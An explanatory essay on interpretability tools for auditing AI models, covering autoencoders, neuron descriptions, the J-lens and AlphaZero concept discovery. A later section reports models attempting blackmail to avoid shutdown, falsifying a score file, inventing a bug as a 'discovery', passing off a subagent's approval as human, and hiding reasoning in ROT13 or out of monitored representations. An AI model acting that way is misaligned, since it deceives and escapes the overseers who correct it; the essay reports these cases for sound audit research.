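The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many it is built to have. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, that feature split into three, including one for letters and one for digits. Both dictionaries are reasonable, so an auditor who wants to list every feature has no obvious point at which to stop enlarging the dictionary.

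Features can also absorb one another. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described features for words starting with a given letter that were inactive on some of those words. A feature for "starts with S" might be inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" already represents the first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" each have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder that keeps them separate needs two features at strength 1 to rebuild the activations for "short", for a penalty of 2λ. If it combines them into a single direction, it needs only one feature at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" could be inactive on a kind of deception common enough to have its own feature, and an auditor who relied on the label would miss it.

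Some features are missing from the autoencoder's dictionary. In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah listed these missing features among the next hurdles for the field. Researchers can measure the total damage by replacing the model's original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer usually reduces a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits would require autoencoders at several layers, which could make the damage worse.

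The usual way of reporting results hides how bad this is. Researchers measure a model's loss, the average penalty for its next-token predictions, and ask how much of it the autoencoder recovers compared with setting the activations to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The autoencoder has then recovered (12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 97% of the loss, which sounds excellent. But models improve slowly as they get more training compute C. According to the formula that DeepMind researchers fitted when they built Chinchilla:

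loss ≈ 1.69 + k / C^0.154

Here k is a constant. The part of the loss that more training could remove rose from 0.31 to 0.61, and by this formula a model with that much loss would have had about 80 times less compute. Nanda replied to Bushnaq that the point seemed right but that the correct curve for a given model is hard to find. He also guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

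### Cammarata's case for neurons

These faults made neurons more attractive again, since a model's own neurons need no reconstruction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Cammarata argues in an October 2026 essay that researchers misread the evidence that first turned them away from neurons.

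Part of that evidence was the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He now blames the network's design, which he says made its later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He says 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are now easy to interpret.

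Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the smallest networks should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons. This is the most persuasive part of the essay because the two explanations predict different results.

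He also rejects the original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, something in a later layer would have to read it from that combination of neurons, and he says nothing does. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

Neurons may be harder to interpret in other image networks. In 2025, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, a network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found the components easier to understand. AlexNet's old design may explain this, as Cammarata argues for InceptionV1. Even so, an auditor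 can't assume that the neurons in a company's model are readable.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", his term for how a neuron develops new meanings from old ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

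He thinks language models are similar. Based on preliminary audits, he estimates that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so in the audits had two related jobs, and even the poles with one main job often had small offshoots. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. He presents the essay containing these figures as a working hypothesis, and no one has independently replicated the audits yet.

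The essay attracted commercial interest as well as enthusiasm. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Other researchers were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Potts thinks the essay doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Hilton thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't consider it a significant update on interpretability as a whole. Cammarata agrees that some readers took his claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

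Superposition and unreadable neurons are separate problems, so Cammarata could be right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with debt in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and chess in the direction (0.71, −0.71). The features are at right angles, so there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both topics. A model could also have superposition and readable neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects neurons to be free of superposition but the residual stream to be full of it. The need to compress information is much greater in the stream, and Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, auditors could read the neurons but would still have trouble following the information that passes between them.

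### How well descriptions predict neurons

Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, tested neurons more systematically in November. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

The researchers first checked how many neurons the model uses. At each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, this increase would be equivalent to losing about two-thirds of the training compute under the Chinchilla formula, so the weak activations do contribute something. Still, the damage is far smaller than in Bushnaq's estimate for an autoencoder, even though this experiment removed activations in every layer at once. The comparison is rough,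 because an autoencoder in the residual stream replaces everything that passes through it, whereas this experiment left the attention components intact.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its uses into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, but those with several important modes had only a few.

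AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire (become strongly active) in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. That is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description such as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most other text.

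An accuracy of 95% can also be less useful than it sounds when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. The judge would find 95 of the 100 but also pick out 4,995 passages in which the neuron doesn't fire. An auditor who searched a company's records using the description alone would mostly find irrelevant cases.

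The simulation test was harder. A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the guesses in its place, and measured how much of the resulting damage this repaired:

score = damage the guesses repair / most damage that could be repaired

The average description scored 73%. This scoring is close to the earlier test of legibility, applied to a neuron's effects, and is much better evidence than a person's impression that a label seems right.

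In the synthesis test, agents used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. A description that only summarised the passages an agent had seen would be unlikely to do this.

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons write to the residual stream, which older studies had often neglected. They used the J-lens to turn each neuron's output vector into words, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so an auditor would not need a new dictionary for every layer. They also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts. All three findings make neurons look more readable than the 2023 scores suggested.

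Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In November 2026, inneratom-ai, a group unconnected with Goodfire, published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which extends the ablation test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep in each model.

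In all four families of ordinary models, which use every neuron at every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
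| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Goodfire figure also omits the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is always on and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, Tigges and colleagues' rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

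Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router, which determines which tokens each expert receives. A neuron may seem to respond to few things because few kinds of tokens reach it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token comes in.

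This is consistent with individual neurons having short descriptions, but it means that the number of descriptions needed to explain each token grows as models get larger. At 15 words per neuron, describing the neurons the largest Gemma 3 uses for one token would take 4.3 million words.

### What a description of strong activity leaves out

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that the study's descriptions were most precise in those ranges. This partly explains how the share of describable neurons could rise so far. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000, always for the same clear reason, and otherwise vary around zero with a typical size of 0.5. A perfect description of the strong activity would explain only about 29% of the variation over all tokens.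 The neuron would fail a test that required a description to explain half the variation, even though it might have one clear function.

Goodfire's focus on strong activity makes sense if weak activity rarely matters. But the rise in loss is an average, which can hide rare failures. A hidden flaw might depend on the combined effect of thousands of weak activations, and descriptions of the neurons' main functions would not reveal it.

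The choice of test text also matters. testingthewaters argues that a theory of what neurons do should make good predictions in new situations, and suggests testing Goodfire's descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The description of the BERT neuron, for example, failed on a new dataset. Jailbreaks are probably the most important of these tests for an auditor, because people who write them look for inputs on which the model behaves unusually.

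### Who decides what counts as one job

Cammarata's 90% figure depends on how finely someone divides concepts. One neuron in his essay responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one concept or several. When he looked only at strong activity in some smaller samples, about 97% of neurons seemed free of arbitrary mixtures of concepts. He warns against taking any single score too seriously, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

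Poor tools can also make a neuron's functions look unrelated. The Titanic neuron sometimes fired in passages that seemed to have nothing to do with ships. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that researchers use five criteria to judge whether a unit has one meaning. They may ask whether the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

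For example, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce "John" both in the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and as the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have almost nothing in common, so the neuron fails the first criterion, but it contributes the same thing to the output each time. An automated description based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

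A claim that a neuron's jobs are "related" is hard to refute, because once researchers know that a neuron responds to two things, they can usually think of some connection between them. An audit should instead judge a description by how well it predicts the neuron's activity. If predicting the neuron well requires the description "the Titanic, other voyages and steam engines", the auditor can use it without deciding how many jobs the neuron has.

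A neuron's weak responses can matter more to an auditor than its main one. Suppose a lending model has a neuron for low income that also responds weakly to surnames common in one ethnic group. Researchers might reasonably label it "low income" and count it among the 90%. A regulator would want to know about the response to surnames, but a study that considered only strong activity would leave it out.

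### From named parts to a decision

Even with accurate labels, an auditor has to find out which neurons changed the decision and what activated them. The weights between neurons are an unreliable guide because superposition creates spurious connections. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson note that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. So a strong connection from a neuron for ethnic surnames to one that promotes refusals would not prove that a lender discriminates, since the two neurons might never be active on the same application.

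Turner and colleagues are looking for a way to remove such misleading weights. They trained a one-layer transformer, broke it down into connections between readable parts, and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps the model's predictions. If this works in larger models, auditors could ignore the connections that don't help the model's predictions, but commercial models have dozens of layers.

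An auditor of a single decision can instead start from the difference between the scores of "approve" and "refuse" and trace only the neurons that contributed to it. These may be a tiny fraction of the 286,000 neurons that a model needs to predict a token well. The labels then help the auditor decide which neurons to switch off first.

testingthewaters proposes a simple standard for such explanations, which is whether they are more informative than just reading the prompt. In the case of the coding agent that used a Slack token, a neuron described as "access tokens" would add nothing, because the token is in the transcript. A neuron for forbidden actions that became active just before the agent used the token would be worth investigating.

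## How much of a model's reasoning can be put into words

An auditor who suspects that a coding agent represented an access token as forbidden may find it quicker to take the agent's whole activation at the moment it acted and translate it into words than to search its neurons for that label. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a tool for this, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Shone and Dunlap also applied it to neurons. Working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of the model's activity corresponds to words that it could say but often doesn't, and that much of its unwritten reasoning depends on this part.

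### From an activation to a list of words

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and change it by a small amount δ. The later layers carry the change forward, so the final vector shifts at that position and at every later one. If δ is small enough, the shift is proportional to it:

shift in the final vector at position t′ ≈ J(t, t′) δ

J(t, t′) is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each number in the final vector and a column for each number in h. The entry in row 5 and column 9, for example, is how much the fifth number of the final vector moves per unit change in the ninth number of h. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

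J_ℓ = the average of J(t, t′) over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts

The prompts are 128-token passages similar to the text that models train on. The average includes later positions because models often compute information before the output requires it.

The last step turns the result into words. The J-lens compares J_ℓh with each token's stored vector u, as the model itself does with its final vector. Leaving aside some rescaling:

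score of word w = u_w · (J_ℓh) = v_w · h, where v_w = J_ℓᵀu_w

Each token therefore has its own direction v_w at each layer. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes up what an activation represents with what the model is doing with it. Suppose that a nudge in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 on every prompt. On a question about legs, it also raises "8" by 1, and on a question about German vocabulary, it also raises "Spinne" by 1. If the nudge raises "8" on only one prompt in 100, the average for "8" is 0.01 while the average for "spider" stays at 0.3, so averaging keeps the word that the direction promotes in general.

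An older tool, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and compares h directly with the stored vectors. It works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones. On a question where the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" until more than halfway through the network. The tuned lens, trained to predict the model's output, gave "red" from early on and mostly missed "Mars". The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next word. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because an auditor can already see the answer and wants to see the steps.

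There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in h, so there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum of J-lens directions. To narrow these down, the researchers allow only a few directions, each with a positive weight:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_kv_k, with k usually at most 25

The J-space is the set of all vectors of this form. The vector in this set nearest to h is h's J-space component, and the remainder lies outside the J-space. The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary, and because many directions overlap, another set of words may fit almost as well. An auditor should therefore treat the list as one reasonable summary of part of the activation.

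### Replacing a spider with an ant

When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readings from the middle layers. To test whether the answer depends on it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. If h contains an amount c_s of the spider direction and c_a of the ant direction, the edit is:

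h → h + (c_a − c_s) v_spider + (c_s − c_a) v_ant

With c_s = 4 and c_a = 0.5, this edit removes 3.5 units of "spider" and adds 3.5 units of "ant". Anything at right angles to both directions doesn't change. When the researchers made the edit at every position in the prompt, the model's top answer changed to "6".

They repeated the test on 50 questions that each required one unspoken step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer. If the spider direction had worked because it already contained some of the answer "8", swapping "spider" for "ant" should have begun to work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6".

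The researchers also built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. Only about 10–15% of the variance in these representations lay in the J-space. Yet swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest changed it on only 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the rest from feeding back into the J-space. This is better evidence than the spider example because the small readable part had more influence than the much larger rest.

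The same edit can change the answers to several kinds of question. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of the 48 for number words. Number swaps failed even though the lens could show the steps of some calculations. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, "21", "42" and "49" reached the top of the readings in that order. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the tokens.

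### A few dozen words and under a tenth of the activity

To measure how much the J-space holds, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens directions until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median was about 25 directions. These never explained more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions explained.

Twenty-five words in the J-space represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read just the first few. The model was apparently representing the category of animals, which the lens could express only as many individual names.

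A list of J-lens words accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a model's activations, so it does very badly on the earlier test of legibility, which measures how much of an activation a description predicts. The list does much better when the test measures effects instead, since changing one word often changes the model's answer predictably. Variance measures the size of a signal, which can be a poor guide to its influence. In the middle layers, the model's MLPs amplify J-lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. An auditor therefore can't infer from the 10% figure what fraction of the model's reasoning is readable.

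Much of what the lens misses seems to have no obvious bearing on an audit, although the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which have gaps of their own. The researchers checked which autoencoder features lined up with the J-space and found that the share peaked at about 15%. Many of the least aligned features dealt with syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

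### What the model can do without it

If the J-space carries the model's unwritten reasoning, removing it should damage reasoning more than other abilities. To test this, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop it from giving its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to near zero.

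The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. However, its scores on summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. This holds when the model can choose from a list of answers, but its score also fell below Haiku's on the TriviaQA quiz, where it has to produce the fact itself.

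The model lost much less accuracy on school maths problems when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing lets the model keep intermediate results in its written text instead of in the J-space. If they are right, more reasoning should pass through the part of the model that the lens can read as models write less of it down.

But some decisions may bypass the J-space. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. *J-Space*, an independent explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, describes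 these as two routes by which the model uses the same fact.

"Spanish" appeared in the readings for all of these tasks, although it affected only some of the answers. A word's presence in the J-space therefore doesn't prove that it influenced a decision. Models can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of the line's length, but numbers appeared in the readings only when the researchers asked how long the line was.

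An auditor should worry about decisions that a model makes as routinely as Sonnet 4.5 ends a line. If a lending model learned to refuse people with certain surnames this routinely, it could do so without any word about ethnicity entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that enough reinforcement in training could make a misaligned behaviour automatic too. They have no method for predicting which tasks will use the J-space.

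The account of the J-space draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects reactions from several fields. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also note that, among other differences from the brain, the model lacks recurrent activity, in which signals circulate through the same circuits. They think the 25 active words probably describe different aspects of a single state of mind.

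Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness are more cautious in the same collection. They accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report. They aren't yet convinced that these form one connected system, because unrelated mechanisms could each produce representations that the lens detects. Whether they do form one system matters for audits as well as for consciousness, since monitoring one shared system would catch more than monitoring whichever representations happen to resemble words.

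### What auditors have read so far

Anthropic's best-known test of the J-lens used a staged blackmail scenario. Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that day. As the model read the emails about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". When the model read about the shutdown, the words included "threat" and "survival". Early in the prompt, the lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

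The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words related to testing, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Model states that the scenario is a test | Model attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Test-related words removed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

In most of the edited runs, the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. But the blackmail rate of zero in the original test had depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

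Nanda finds the readings fairly persuasive but has doubts about the edit. In his commentary, he points out that the edit might just make the model less likely to write words such as "test", and that leaving them out of its reasoning may change what it writes next. He still expects a real effect in the same direction.

In another case, from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-lens readings as the model typed the false figures, and "realistic" appeared over the sentence where it decided to make the edit. The transcript already showed that the model had falsified the file. The readings added some evidence that it represented the edit as deceptive and was not just confused about what the user wanted.

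In another session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in its text. In a third session, the model got a subordinate agent to approve an action and then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message.

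These examples also show how much the auditor has to infer. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to describe the scenario, while in the software session it describes a bug the model invented. When Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team, it ignored them without explanation, and the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", apparently because the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. So "fake" can be a sign of dishonesty or of justified suspicion. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other or whom they concern, so an automatic alarm for "fake" would not distinguish these cases.

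Nanda says that on first reading he would not have thought of the manipulation attempt as an explanation. He values the lens mainly for suggesting possibilities that auditors can test, and he expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

The lens also worked on two models that researchers had deliberately given flaws. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its readings included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests. The other had learned to exploit biases in the reward models that score AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Its readings included "reward" and "bias" even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?", while neither word appeared with the logit lens. Nanda is impressed by the second result, but cautions that training a model on a narrow subject can leave it representing that subject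 all the time. A flaw that arose in ordinary training might be much less obvious.

### Reasoning in code

A model might also write out its reasoning in a form that people can't read. Ching Fang and Samuel Marks tested a simple case in *Unsupervised Decoding of Encoded Reasoning Using Language Model Interpretability* (2025). They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Its final answers stayed in plain English.

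Fang and Marks then applied the logit lens to the model's activations. In the middle-to-late layers, the readings often gave the English words behind the code. They combined these readings with automatic paraphrasing and reconstructed much of the reasoning without using examples of the code paired with its translation. Gurnee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at decoding a similar letter-shifting cipher after they removed its most active J-lens directions.

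The ROT13 experiment suggests that a model's activations can sometimes be read even when the text it writes can't. But ROT13 is an easy case, because it is common on the internet and the model had learned to reason in English before it learned to use the code. A model that developed its own shorthand during long training might have no English version of its reasoning left to recover.

Models might instead learn to keep suspicious words out of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while ignoring an unrelated concept. The concept appeared in the J-space less often than when they asked the models to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. Current models therefore seem to have only partial control over what appears there. When the researchers instead told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the concept, it nearly always appeared, and "damn" appeared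 with it in 82% of trials.

Training can change the J-space more reliably. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Afterwards, its average dishonesty score on a test about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the J-space, and removing 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. This is good evidence that the words affected behaviour. However, Amodei's advice not to train on scans would also apply to J-lens readings.

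### Gaps in the readings

Each J-lens direction stands for one token, so the lens splits longer words and phrases. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an auditor has to realise they belong together. For rarer concepts, the first fragment may be unrecognisable.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two remedies. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then used the model's average activation just before each word to find a direction for it. This lens could identify "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, but it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The oracle lens uses two additional trained models to propose whole phrases. In the blackmail scenario, it produced "personal leverage over him", much clearer than "black". But it takes more compute, and the phrases it finds account for only about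 31% of the variance in the activations after rescaling.

The readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the network. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens misses what is there. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense.

Better averaging may reduce the noise. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses for open models, includes the R-lens, which calculates the Jacobian differently and gives cleaner readings in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, build on the R-lens with the J++ lens. They found that some positions in the training text add a lot of noise to the average, so they sort each layer's activations into clusters, calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard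 the bad clusters. They also filter out words that keep appearing for no good reason. In their tests, the J++ lens found unspoken steps more reliably than either of the other two lenses. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts. They confirmed that the model represents some concepts in English when it works in other languages, and that swapping these concepts changes its answers. Their tests that asked the model to hold a concept in mind were moderately successful. Their tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

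The test closest to the spider example was inconclusive. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping that step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions. He is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives partial access to it.

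*J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a less favourable result. On one of the post's measures, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, and it usually ranked the correct answer hundreds or thousands of places down the list. Too little data is probably not the cause, since using 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference, and Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten prompts to beat the older lenses on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may be too small or too old to have a J-space like Claude's. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models and say they don't know how the J-space depends on size. An auditor would have to check that the lens works on a particular model before trusting it.

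Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. Nanda's team also found that when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, tokens meaning "what does it mean" often appeared in the J-space, sometimes just before "song" or "poem". The Claude experiments had not found this. Qwen initially recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Nanda considers the evidence preliminary. He suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar representations, which the J-lens can't identify because no single English token names them.

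## Whether models hold concepts that people lack

A concept that no person has ever had would be much harder to find in a model than a thought familiar to English speakers, such as "what does it mean", because nobody would know what to look for. The possibility that models hold such concepts is the most troubling of the three reasons for doubting that model internals have a short human description, and the direct evidence on it is thin. Much of that evidence comes from chess, where the best programs play far better than any person and so may use concepts that people lack. Centuries of recorded games show roughly what people know, and researchers can test a new idea by checking whether it leads to better moves.

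### Chess ideas missing from human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still accurately read many human chess concepts from its activations. This finding supports the view that different minds develop similar concepts when they deal with the same world.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people don't share. They treated a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses the one it rates best. If some idea motivated the choice, the positions along the chosen continuation should contain more of that idea than those along a rejected one. The researchers therefore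 looked for a v with few nonzero entries such that, at every step t:

v · (activations on the chosen line) > v · (activations on the rejected line)

They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also focused on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were more likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in training.

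Many directions found in this way are useless or already known, so the researchers applied two filters. To check that a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first on human games and then on its own. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

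Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
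| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. With so few puzzles, chance or differences in difficulty could explain some of these changes. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers checked for this with the AI student, which learned less from random AlphaZero positions than from positions chosen for a concept, but not with the grandmasters. The results are fairly good evidence that strong players can learn from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

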